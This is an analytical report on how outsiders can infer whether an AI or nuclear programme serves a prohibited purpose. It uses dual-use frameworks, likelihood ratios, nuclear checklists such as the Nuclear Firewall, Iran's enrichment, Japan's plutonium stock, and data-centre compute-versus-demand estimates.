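# Inferring prohibited purpose in dual-use AI programmes from circumstantial evidence

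## Why the purpose of AI work has to be inferred from its surroundings

A technology is dual-use when it can serve both permitted and prohibited ends without physical change. The classic example is a uranium enrichment plant, which can produce uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Artificial intelligence is also dual-use, because the chips, training methods and engineers behind a commercial assistant could also produce a model that selects targets or helps design weapons. Outsiders can rarely examine the work itself, so they have to infer its purpose from circumstantial evidence, such as the programme's size, funding, purchases, hiring and secrecy, and its leaders' public statements. Nuclear inspectors and export control officials have made such judgements for decades, and most of the available methods come from them.

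Google's large data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, illustrates the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research group's public database, lists its capacity in September 2026 as about 199,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The entry also lists 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment, a capital cost of $9 billion, four types of Google's own chips, and a projected capacity of 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but labels this "speculative".

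The figures are inferences. Analysts find a site through news and satellite images, examine imagery, permits and company disclosures, and then use models to estimate power, chips and cost, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat. The database's coverage is also partial. When it opened, its 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

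Omaha is, by all public signs, an ordinary commercial site. If the chips in a similar building trained a customer assistant in March and a model to plan air strikes in April, the roof, cooling plant and power lines would look the same in both months. Job advertisements and public contracts might give slight clues to the change. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that satellites show a data centre's rough scale and other sources may give an approximate idea of its hardware, but general-purpose hardware can run almost any computation for almost any reason. Outsiders cannot tell what the machines are computing, or why, unless the operator reveals it or a spy finds out.

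### Two information problems

Nearly every technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone explains little. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) replaces that label with two dimensions, each of which creates a different problem for a state that wants to know what a rival is doing.

Distinguishability is the ease with which an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the technology's physical properties, how far the military and civilian development paths diverge, visible patterns of deployment, and how fast someone could convert a civilian asset into a military one. When distinguishability is low, other states can observe a violation without recognising it, so they need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect it.

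Long-range rockets show that military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s American analysts knew where the main Soviet space launch facilities were, but the same boosters and pads served both space flights and nuclear missiles. The United States therefore demanded extensive inspections as part of a proposed missile freeze in 1964. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites, so observers could infer a rocket's purpose from its surroundings at a distance. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed limits on missiles. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this shift to changes in the rockets and their deployment rather than to better satellites.

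Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. High integration creates a disclosure problem, because an inspector who comes to check one thing learns about many others. For example, a visit to a shipyard to count battleships would also expose the merchant vessels and the rest of the fleet. Nuclear technology has narrower uses. An American official argued in 1967 that outsiders could often locate nuclear facilities but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". States nonetheless accepted safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's system of declarations, accounting and inspections for nuclear material. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept inspections because a tour of a reactor reveals very little about a country's army.

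| | Niche technology | Highly integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states avoid inspections or restrict them |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of fissile material: detection is hard, but states can tolerate intrusive inspections | Satellites since 1970, drones, cyber weapons: both problems at once |

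Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". They tested the scheme on 24 weapons technologies and found that arms control had failed for almost every technology in that corner. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

They expect the same of AI. Any sign of military use would lie deep inside the software, and states would refuse to let inspectors examine it because the same technology will run through many other military and commercial systems. This forecast is plausible, but the study did not test it. AI was not among the 24 cases, and the study's rules excluded technologies that merely enable or improve a weapon, which fairly describes much military AI.

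The placement also hides differences between the parts of an AI system. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applied the framework to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. Hickey rated distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for computing power, medium for the software around a finished model and high for the hardware it is attached to. These ratings are one author's judgements, but the ordering makes sense. Training a model from scratch takes enormous resources, but fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, takes far fewer, so conversion from civilian to military use can be quick and leave little trace. An analyst who waits for the clearest sign, a model installed in a weapon, will have the least time to act.

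Nuclear arms inspectors could sometimes solve this problem by measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable measurement exists for an AI model's purpose. Interpretability research, which tries to translate a network's inner workings into terms people can understand, does not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

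Harack and colleagues dispute this pessimistic conclusion, objecting that earlier work declaring AI unverifiable did not consider techniques that let a state prove facts about a computation without revealing the data. In one of their schemes, hardware in a data centre produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix what the data were without disclosing them. The operator later submits the real data to a jointly secured neutral facility, which checks that they match the commitments and tests them against the agreed rules. If this worked, it would reduce the disclosure problem and with it the detection problem. The disagreement with Vaynman and Volpe is over whether states can build such a system and would trust it. Harack and colleagues themselves rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today, and as verifiable only after about five years of serious effort, so for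 now outsiders have to rely on the surroundings of AI work to infer its purpose.

### Who draws the inference, and under what law

Three groups do this work. Export licensing officers decide whether a foreign buyer may have a controlled chip or machine. Exporters often have to judge before any official does, because catch-all clauses require a licence even for an unlisted item when the seller knows, or has reason to know, of a forbidden end use or end user. Intelligence agencies have the widest range of evidence, including intercepted messages, human sources and images, but their findings are hard to use because publishing one may expose its source.

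Proposed agreements would add new judges of compliance. In the scheme of Harack and colleagues, one state, the "Prover", tries to show that it is complying, and another, the "Verifier", weighs all the available evidence. Inspectors would check buildings and hardware, and assessors would examine code, data and models inside tightly controlled facilities. Intelligence agencies would keep a supporting role, mainly searching for undeclared sites. That search would still rest on inference, because a state that opens its declared data centres to visitors cannot easily prove that it has no others.

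No treaty in force bans AI development, either by purpose (work towards a certain class of weapon, say) or by capability (models above a certain power, whatever they are for). The most prominent negotiation, on autonomous weapons, has not produced a ban. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported on 21 November that a week of talks in Geneva had ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a result. Calling an AI programme "prohibited" today therefore means either that it breaches an export rule or other existing obligation, or that it would breach an agreement not yet in force, such as a draft treaty on superintelligence.

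### Indicators, likelihood ratios and base rates

An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely, or less likely, if a programme has a prohibited purpose. Its strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the programme has a prohibited purpose divided by its probability if the programme is innocent. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. The base rate is the share of comparable programmes that have the prohibited purpose, and the analyst starts from it before considering the evidence on a particular programme.

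An everyday example is a manager who wonders whether an absent employee is really ill. Suppose that 5 in every 100 absences are fake, which is the base rate, and that the manager treats a Monday absence as an indicator. If 40 percent of fake absences and 20 percent of genuine ones fall on a Monday, the likelihood ratio is 2. Out of 100 absences, 2 fake ones and 19 genuine ones will then fall on a Monday, so a manager who accuses everyone absent on a Monday will be wrong 19 times in 21. The indicator doubles the odds that an absence is fake, but the suspicion remains weak because the base rate is low. If the manager had noticed only that the employee reported the illness by telephone, which honest and dishonest employees do equally often, the ratio would have been 1 and the odds would not have changed.

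Both dimensions of dual-use technology weaken the evidence. Where military and civilian work look alike, most physical observations have likelihood ratios close to 1. The size of a data centre, for example, is weak evidence of a weapons programme in a country where commercial firms build equally large ones. Integration makes a refusal of inspection less informative. If inspection would expose trade secrets and unrelated military systems, an innocent state also has good reason to refuse it, so refusal is weaker evidence of guilt than it would be for a niche technology. Turning likelihood ratios into a probability with Bayes' theorem also requires a base rate, and for AI even a rough figure is hard to defend because no treaty defines the violation and no inspectorate has a record of past cases.

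### Capability, purpose and decision

Arguments about suspicious programmes often confuse what a programme can do with what it is for and whether anyone has decided to misuse it. The American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s illustrate the difference. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The request was reasonable as a claim about capability, because a spacecraft that can meet a satellite in orbit to repair it can also meet one to wreck it. The Americans replied with a claim about purpose, saying they would not use the shuttle as a weapon, but Vaynman and Volpe recount that they struggled to find any way for Moscow to check this. Even a perfect check could not have ruled out a later decision to misuse the shuttle, because a new government could have given it a different mission.

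Each question needs different evidence. Chips, power and test results bear on capability, while customers, funding and specialised data bear on purpose. Hickey observes that whether an AI system is civilian or military depends on who uses it, and that a fine-tuning dataset reveals more about a developer's aims than the large general dataset used in the first stage of training. Evidence of a decision is scarcer, and usually consists of orders, leaders' words or a sudden change in behaviour. Capability can also grow without a prohibited purpose. In 1968 the State Department concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful nuclear programmes would be the nearest to a bomb, but it was describing their reactors and laboratories and did not claim that any of them wanted one.

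The decision to use an AI model for a weapon may come very late. A company can build its data centre, hire its staff and train a general model for wholly commercial reasons, and describe all of it truthfully. A government can then have the finished model fine-tuned for a weapon at a small fraction of the original cost.

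## Setting up the question: the prohibited act, the innocent explanations and the checklist

If a government fine-tunes a company's commercial model for use in a weapon, which of them has broken the rules depends on what the rules ban. If they ban AI for that class of weapon, only the government has broken them. If they ban very large training runs, it could be only the company, because the original training may exceed the limit while the fine-tuning falls far below it. An analyst therefore needs to establish which act is prohibited before deciding which facts would count as evidence.

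### Naming the prohibited act

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is a purpose-based prohibition, a rule that bans work because of what it is for. It belongs to the convention under which governments are discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. The protocol forbids using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but armies may still use lasers to measure distances. An inspector who finds a powerful laser therefore has to work out what its designers meant it to do.

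A capability-based prohibition bans work because of what it produces or how large it is, whatever its purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. No government has adopted it. They define superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so their draft limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not normally go above 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, used about three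 times that upper limit in training.

The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared and monitored building. This makes the main limit hard to break on an undeclared cluster of legal size, because 16 H100s at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and therefore about two years to perform 10²⁴.

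Under this draft, analysts would seldom have to infer purpose, because its definitions require the parties to assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. The assumption would hold even if a developer proved that the model was for customer service.

The value of each indicator therefore depends on the rule. The table compares a hypothetical ban on AI for one class of weapon with the training and chip limits in the draft agreement. The ratings are judgements based on the wording of the rules, since neither set of rules has a record of cases.

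| Indicator | Ban on AI for one class of weapon | Ban on training above a set size |
|---|---|---|
| Military funding or customers | Useful | Almost worthless: civilian and military runs break the limit alike |
| Very large computing capacity | Weak | Central |
| Training data specific to the weapon | Strong | Weak |
| Hiring experts in general model training | Weak | Useful |
| Large chip clusters at undeclared sites | Useful at most | A violation in itself |
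| Many ordinary paying customers | Some reassurance | Almost no reassurance |

Purpose still matters in parts of the draft. The technical body that administers it could exempt work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the research restrictions don't cover projects that serve a specific application. A laboratory that claims such an exemption is making a claim about its purpose, and somebody has to test it. Scher and colleagues also accept less invasive checks on sensitive military and intelligence computers, which may have nothing to do with AI. A large training run could be hidden on those computers, so a military connection could still matter.

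*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could police the research ban that accompanies the training limits. Scher defines "high-risk" organisations by their expertise, their resources and the similarity of their lawful work to the banned research. OpenAI and Anthropic qualify, and military ties are not part of the definition. Banned research may need little hardware. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, an amount Scher considers effectively undetectable. Evidence of such small-scale research would have to come mainly from whistleblowers, interviews, searches and intelligence.

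A rule must also specify how early in the work a violation begins. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves this unclear. It forbids most states from manufacturing nuclear weapons, but it doesn't define a nuclear weapon or specify what evidence would show an attempt to make one. A Soviet draft of September 1965 would also have forbidden states to "prepare for the manufacture" of weapons, but the final text omits those words. Carlson, in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, argues that the ban on manufacture should still cover preparation. An analyst who accepts this reading would look for more than a weapon under construction, because a uranium enrichment plant with no clear civil use may already be a step in making one.

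The drafters of a ban on an AI weapon would face the same choice. They could decide that the violation begins at deployment, at fine-tuning or at the collection of training data. An earlier starting point would give more warning, but more innocent work would resemble the violation.

### Writing down the innocent explanations

A likelihood ratio depends partly on how probable an observation is if the programme is innocent, and analysts can estimate that only if they say what the innocent programme would be. "It might be peaceful" is too vague to predict any observations, unlike "it makes isotopes for hospitals". Writing the innocent explanations down before looking at the evidence also makes it harder to invent an excuse for a friendly state or to overlook one for a rival.

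*Toward a Nuclear Firewall* (Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) shows how much a specific explanation can commit a state to. If a research reactor really supplies hospitals, its operators should produce no more than they can show demand for, certify the product's quality, and have arrangements to market and distribute it. If a rocket programme is for launching satellites, it should have insurance and ground stations to receive the satellites' signals. If a laboratory says it handles a sensitive metal for materials science, an inquirer can ask for the scientific articles.

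"Innocent" here means permitted, which can include military as well as civilian uses. Carlson notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty implicitly allows some military uses of nuclear energy, such as submarine reactors. Similarly, a ban on one class of AI weapon would still let an army use AI for translation or lorry maintenance. An analyst who listed only commercial explanations would treat every defence contract as a sign of guilt.

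The innocent explanations for a large cluster of AI chips with no visible product might include an unreleased commercial model, a landlord renting chips to other firms, a weather centre, a trading firm and permitted military work. A landlord should have tenants and a price list, and a weather centre should have forecasts and meteorologists. If the operator claims to be a landlord but has no tenants after two years, that explanation has failed, although another may still be true.

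Listing the innocent explanations takes more work than it seems to. Dalton and colleagues acknowledge that a full list for nuclear activities would need experts in fields from oil drilling to nuclear medicine. An equivalent list for AI would need people who know how trading firms and weather centres buy computers, and few arms control specialists do.

### Three nuclear checklists

After writing down the prohibited act and the innocent explanations, the analyst needs a list of things to look for. Nuclear specialists have built such lists in different ways, and how a list was built affects how far a user should trust it.

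Dougherty (1978), *A Summary of Indicators of Nth Country Weapon Development Programs*, is an early checklist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. It covers what an outsider could observe to help decide whether "country X" was developing nuclear explosives. Earlier work had imagined various weapons programmes in unnamed countries and sorted their observable signs into six categories. Dougherty expanded the list after talking to colleagues at the laboratory. The categories are the manufacture of nuclear materials, their chemical processing, development and testing, scientific personnel (for example, leading scientists who suddenly stop publishing), delivery systems, and the evasion of safeguards. The underlying assumption is that weapons programmes differ in detail but have to reach much the same technical goals.

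This method requires people who know how to build the weapon but doesn't require past cases, which makes it attractive for AI, where there is no established record of violations. However, imagining a weapons programme shows only what a guilty state would do. Dougherty did not estimate how often innocent states do the same things, so the list helps estimate only one of the two probabilities in each likelihood ratio.

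Carlson's list began as a chapter in a book of 2014, and Carlson revised it after the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear activities. Its main concern is the state that builds up a weapons option in declared facilities under inspection, because such criteria are of little use against a programme that nobody knows about. Carlson gives nine warning signs:

1. enrichment of uranium, or recovery of plutonium from used fuel, on a scale that does not match the state's nuclear power programme;
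2. stockpiles of sensitive material beyond civil needs;
3. illicit purchases;
4. unusual types of facility, or unusual ways of running them;
5. violations of safeguards or poor cooperation with inspectors;
6. apparent work on the weapon itself;
7. development of delivery systems that could carry a nuclear warhead;
8. a location in a region of tension, or another strategic motive;
9. military involvement in a "civil" programme.

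Carlson treats any one of these as a warning and a combination as grounds for serious concern, and judges that Iran would meet all nine. This is weak support for the list, because Carlson developed it with Iran in mind. South Korea, which has a good record, is a harder test. It meets the eighth criterion because Carlson calls the Korean Peninsula a region of tension, but Carlson also writes that there is "no serious suggestion" that its intentions are anything but peaceful. At least one criterion can therefore raise a false alarm solely because of where a state is located.

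The third checklist, the Nuclear Firewall, came out of a six-year project at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation in Washington. Dalton and colleagues consulted dozens of experts and officials from states with and without nuclear weapons. They arranged the technical signs in four domains: reactors and fuel, weapons research, delivery systems, and "militarisation" (the steps that bring a weapon into military service). They then added contextual factors. Fifteen have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the state has an independent nuclear regulator, and six, such as diplomatic isolation, need more judgement.

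Dalton and colleagues looked for contextual factors that experts from different countries would accept and that anyone could observe in public. A diplomat can then cite the evidence without exposing an intelligence source. They also wanted the checklist to be neutral between countries, so that a state's identity would not prejudice the result. Neutrality makes the method more acceptable to governments, but it is in tension with using base rates. Two states with identical reactors may deserve different degrees of suspicion if one has a long record of violations, and the Firewall partly accounts for this by including such a record among its factors.

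### The five Cs and the use of what is missing

The Firewall's "5Cs" are five questions about a programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency already asks about the first two, completeness and correctness, when it examines a state's declaration of its nuclear activities. Completeness means that the state has left nothing out, and correctness that what it has declared is accurate. Dalton and colleagues added three more:

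- **Compatibility** is the fit between an activity and its stated purpose, including its scale, its timing and its economics. Making reactor fuel years before the state has a reactor to use it is a poor fit.
- **Cohesion** is the extent to which separate activities join up into the known elements of a weapons programme.
- **Consistency** is the extent to which the programme has the usual features of civil nuclear work, such as rules on safety, security, environmental protection and liability for accidents.

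A high score is reassuring for four of the Cs but alarming for cohesion, which measures how closely a programme resembles a weapons programme. Cohesion and consistency compare the same facts with opposite models. An analyst who used only cohesion would repeat the weakness of the Los Alamos list.

Assessing completeness and correctness requires a declaration, and no international inspectorate receives one for AI. The draft superintelligence agreement would require such a declaration: each party would have to register its large chip clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. For now, an analyst can apply the other three Cs and check company statements as a partial substitute for the first two.

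The Firewall also works at two levels. At the first level, the analyst asks whether a single activity's stated purpose can explain its technical details, materials and quantities. An enrichment plant that produces only the low-enriched uranium used in power stations may pass this test. At the second level, the analyst asks whether the whole programme looks credible. If the state has no plant to turn the enriched uranium into fuel, no independent regulator and no reactors due to open, the enrichment plant makes little sense as part of a power programme. Dalton and colleagues present this second assessment as their own innovation, and observe that the nuclear-armed states routinely make the first kind in private.

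Much of the second assessment concerns what a programme lacks. Civilian work often has to meet demands that weapons work can ignore, including commercial finance, quality assurance, certification, product liability and marketing. A government could imitate all of these as a cover, but doing so would cost money and involve many people, so their absence is more informative than their presence.

A missing feature is useful evidence only if an innocent programme would display it openly. Failure to find prohibited work is not useful evidence of innocence, because a guilty state has reason to hide it. Dalton and colleagues warn against treating a lack of evidence about nuclear fuel production as proof that no weapons programme exists, since the state may have concealed the plant or may plan to obtain the material from abroad at a late stage.

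Dalton and colleagues report testing the Firewall on historical and contemporary cases, both of proliferation and of peaceful development, and conclude that it can withstand incomplete information and deliberate deception. The Firewall's questions are careful, but the paper does not name the cases or give the results, so a reader cannot tell how often the method cleared a guilty state or accused an innocent one. Dalton and colleagues also used the cases to refine the framework, which would explain part of any good fit. They turned the indicators into a scoring algorithm, but only as a proof of concept, and they call for independent tests and more rigorous statistical work. They are willing to accept false alarms because they want the results to start early conversations with a state. Accepting them would be much harder to defend if a bad score led directly to sanctions or sabotage.

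### A template of an ordinary civilian AI programme

We can apply the Firewall's method to AI by describing what an ordinary civilian developer looks like from outside. The template below is an original illustration with no official standing, and nobody has tested it. It applies to purpose-based bans and describes a company that develops general models for sale.

| Feature | What an outsider would expect to find | Innocent programmes that may lack it |
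|---|---|---|
| Customers | Unrelated outside users, support staff, public complaints | State laboratories, hedge funds, start-ups before launch |
| Prices | Published rates, or contracts that bear some relation to costs | State laboratories, hedge funds, developers who give models away |
| Releases | Dated models that outsiders can try | Hedge funds, start-ups before launch, some state laboratories |
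| Safety documents | Test results, rules of use, a way to report faults | Small start-ups, organisations that use models only internally |
| Investors | Identifiable backers who expect a return | State laboratories, firms that pay from their own profits |

The five features support one another. Investors want revenue, which requires customers, who need a product they can try at a price they know. A developer with expensive chips and patient backers but no plan for a product is therefore odd as a business, even if each fact alone has an easy explanation. Releases are probably the hardest feature to fake, because outsiders can test the model and compare its performance with the computing power the developer has bought. A company that owned enough chips for a leading model but released only a weak one would need to explain how it was using the rest.

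The template is much weaker than the nuclear one it is based on. Civil nuclear power has international conventions on safety and liability, national regulators, and guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency on how to set up a programme, so a state that ignores them stands out. AI has few settled norms of this kind. Respectable developers differ in what they publish about safety and whether they charge for their models, and a practice that is standard one year may be unusual the next.

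The right-hand column shows a more serious problem, which is that an innocent organisation can look like a weapons programme on several rows at once. A state laboratory may have no prices because taxpayers fund it. A start-up may spend years on research before it sells anything. A hedge fund may train models only for its own trading and keep them secret from competitors. A few invented numbers show how much this matters.

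In a hypothetical group of 100 innocent programmes with large clusters, 80 are ordinary commercial developers, of which 2 have no outside customers. The other 20 are state laboratories, start-ups and hedge funds, of which 16 have none. If half of all prohibited programmes also have no outside customers, an analyst who compares a suspect only with commercial developers will get a likelihood ratio of 20 (50 percent divided by 2.5 percent). Using all 100 innocent programmes lowers the ratio to about 2.8 (50 percent divided by 18 percent), so leaving out the laboratories, start-ups and hedge funds makes the evidence look about seven times stronger than it is.

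A separate template for each innocent explanation would help, and Dalton and colleagues recommend the same for nuclear work. A state laboratory should have a budget line, scientific users and usually publications. A start-up should have backers who can describe the intended product, and a hedge fund should have traders, clients' money and filings with a financial regulator. However, a government looking for a cover story can choose whichever template requires the least public evidence, and a privately owned trading firm would be a good choice. Dalton and colleagues suggest keeping some details of a checklist secret to make this harder, but admit that secrecy may make the checklist less effective at deterring cheating.

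The template would also clear a company whose model a defence ministry later fine-tunes for a banned weapon, because the company's customers, prices and investors would all be real. The template's rows hardly matter under a capability-based ban. OpenAI and Anthropic have customers, published prices and well-known investors, but Scher classes both as high-risk organisations because they have the skill and resources to do the prohibited research.

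## Comparing computing capacity with declared civilian need

An outside analyst who knows roughly how many people use an ordinary developer's models can estimate how many chips are needed to serve them. The analyst then estimates how many chips the developer has, subtracts those needed for declared civilian uses, and looks for an explanation of the remainder.

Nuclear negotiators have applied the same test to uranium enrichment. In November 2013 Iran and six other powers agreed that a final deal would allow an Iranian enrichment programme "consistent with practical needs". Hibbs (2014), in *Iran's Centrifuges and Bushehr*, warned that the justified size of the programme depended on which needs the negotiators counted. It could range from a small plant to fuel research reactors to a very large one to fuel power stations.

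### Iran's enrichment and its one power reactor

Engineers measure an enrichment plant's capacity in separative work units (SWU) a year. Carlson gives the industry's rule of thumb that a national plant is economic only if it supplies at least 20 power reactors, which takes around 3 million SWU a year. Iran had one power reactor, at Bushehr. Hibbs estimated that it needed about 100,000 SWU a year, and under a 1992 agreement Russia was to supply the reactor's fuel for its whole working life.

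Iran's statements of need did not match the reactors it had. In July 2014 its atomic energy chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said on television that Iran would need at least 190,000 separative work units (SWU) once Russia's fuel contract expired. He said the figure allowed for two research reactors, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Atomic Chief Outlines Country's Enrichment Need in TV Interview* (2014). One of them, at Arak, would have added at most 2,340 SWU. King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) concluded that the number was clearly too high for Bushehr and much too low for the five to 20 power reactors that officials hoped to build. Iranian spokesmen later mentioned 1 million SWU, enough to fuel about ten reactors like Bushehr. Carlson calculates that this is 200 times the capacity the 2015 agreement allowed.

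Iran's enrichment plant in 2014 had a capacity of about 24,000 SWU, a quarter of what it needed for its declared purpose of fuelling the Bushehr power station. Subtracting civilian need from capacity would therefore have shown no excess. But a bomb takes far less enrichment than a power station. Carlson estimates that a plant of 1 million SWU could make enough material for one weapon in as little as two days, compared with 12 months at the capacity allowed in 2015. Both figures work out to roughly 5,000 SWU per weapon, so a plant just large enough to fuel Bushehr could instead produce material for about 20 weapons a year. An analyst therefore has to compare capacity with what the prohibited work requires, as well as with civilian need.

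An uneconomic plant could have innocent explanations. Iran may have doubted that Russia would keep supplying fuel, or it may have named a high figure to bargain it down. Carlson's rule would also count against Brazil, which has no nuclear weapons and has spent decades developing centrifuges that met about 5 percent of its enrichment demand in 2014. But Hibbs pointed out a further weakness in Iran's explanation: Iran had no licence for the design of Bushehr's fuel and no quality assurance programme for making it, and Russia would never let Iran load home-made fuel without safety assurances and liability cover. Even if Iran had enriched the uranium, it could not have used it in the reactor.

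The level of enrichment was much stronger evidence than the capacity, because innocent programmes almost never make highly enriched uranium. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) notes that uranium enriched above 20 percent has few legitimate peaceful uses. Fortune (2025) reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its last report before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 percent at 408.6 kilograms as of 17 May. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent, a short technical step away. The IAEA's September report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), estimated that the stock had reached 440.9 kilograms by the day the attacks began. It described Iran as the only Non-Proliferation Treaty member without nuclear weapons to have produced highly enriched uranium.

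### Japan's plutonium

Japan has far more separated plutonium than its reactors are using, and no known weapons plan. Separated plutonium can go into reactor fuel or bombs. Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of it at the end of 2025, and its reactors used none that year (Office for Atomic Energy Policy, *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan*, 2026). The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected one power station to use about 0.7 tonnes in the 2026 financial year. At that rate the stock would last more than 60 years, although Japan's policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose.

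Carlson lists a stock of plutonium beyond fuel needs as a warning sign, and Japan has one. Yet Levite and Dalton find little public evidence that Japan has active plans for a weapon, though they think it could probably build one within months. The IAEA found no sign in 2025 that Japan had diverted or hidden nuclear material. States may have several reasons for stopping short of a weapon, but Japan's excess built up because it separated the plutonium for reactors that were then slow to restart, as the Associated Press (2018) reported.

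The plutonium's location supports that explanation. About 34.5 tonnes are in Britain and France, and a government hoarding material for bombs would be unlikely to leave more than three quarters of it abroad. The other 9.9 tonnes are in Japan, so the location is only partly reassuring.

The next few years will test the explanation further. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant may recover up to 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the 2027 financial year and 1.4 tonnes in 2028, while power companies plan to use about 0.7 tonnes in 2027 and none in 2028. The operators say recovered plutonium takes about four years to reach a power station as fuel, which would account for a temporary rise in the stock. If the stock were still growing in the mid-2030s, slow restarts would no longer be a good explanation.

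### A hypothetical AI site

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site, drawing about 130 megawatts, and says it uses them to serve 30 million users of a general assistant. The table estimates how much of this capacity those users need. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and the table counts only those the model writes.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
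|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 100,000 chips × 1,000 tokens a second × 86,400 seconds | 8.64 trillion tokens a day |
| Average need | 30 million users × 50,000 tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens a day |
| Need at peak times | 1.5 trillion × 2 | 3 trillion tokens a day, or about 35% of capacity |
| Remainder | 65% of 100,000 chips | 65,000 chips |
| Training possible with the remainder | 65,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second × 100 days | About 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations |

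In 100 days, the 65,000 spare chips could perform nearly half as many operations as the largest known training run. Epoch AI lists that run as Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

But the result depends heavily on how people use the assistant. For 2026, 50,000 output tokens a day is a reasonable average. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. If a billion people account for that traffic, and the models generate one output token for every eight input tokens they process, each person receives a little under 50,000 output tokens a day. Some people use far more. Epoch AI calculates that Meta employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day.

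If AI agents, which carry out long tasks for users, tripled the use per person, peak need would rise to 9 trillion tokens a day. That is more than the site can produce, so it would no longer have excess capacity. The same would happen if one user in ten began using as many tokens as a Meta employee and the others' use stayed the same. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents need more tokens for longer tasks, so a rise of this size would not be surprising.

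The capacity figure is just as uncertain, because a chip produces fewer tokens when each request includes a long document or a lot of code. Epoch AI estimated how fast 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, for three request lengths. The next table applies those speeds to the hypothetical site, counting each recent chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per second, per H100-equivalent | Share of the site that 30 million users need at peak times |
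|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | About 2,400 | 15% |
| 25,000 | About 700 | 50% |
| 128,000 | About 60 | Nearly six times the whole site |

An outsider who sees only the building and the number of users cannot tell which row applies. The same 30 million people could leave most of the site idle or need more computing than it can supply. An analyst should therefore report civilian need as a range, and ask the company for the average length of its requests and the size of its model before treating any excess capacity as suspicious.

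### Ordinary reasons for spare chips

An innocent developer uses chips for research as well as for serving users. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, and gave research a larger share in 2024. If the hypothetical company used as many chips for research as for serving users, the unexplained remainder would fall from 65,000 chips to about 30,000.

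Research also leaves chips idle. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest goes on experiments, in which chips sit unused between runs, after failed jobs and while engineers look for faults. Chips reserved for busy periods also sit idle at other times. The hypothetical site keeps 35,000 chips for its users but needs only half of them on average, and the others could train a model at night. A reserve can therefore explain idle chips innocently, but it could also supply computing power for prohibited work.

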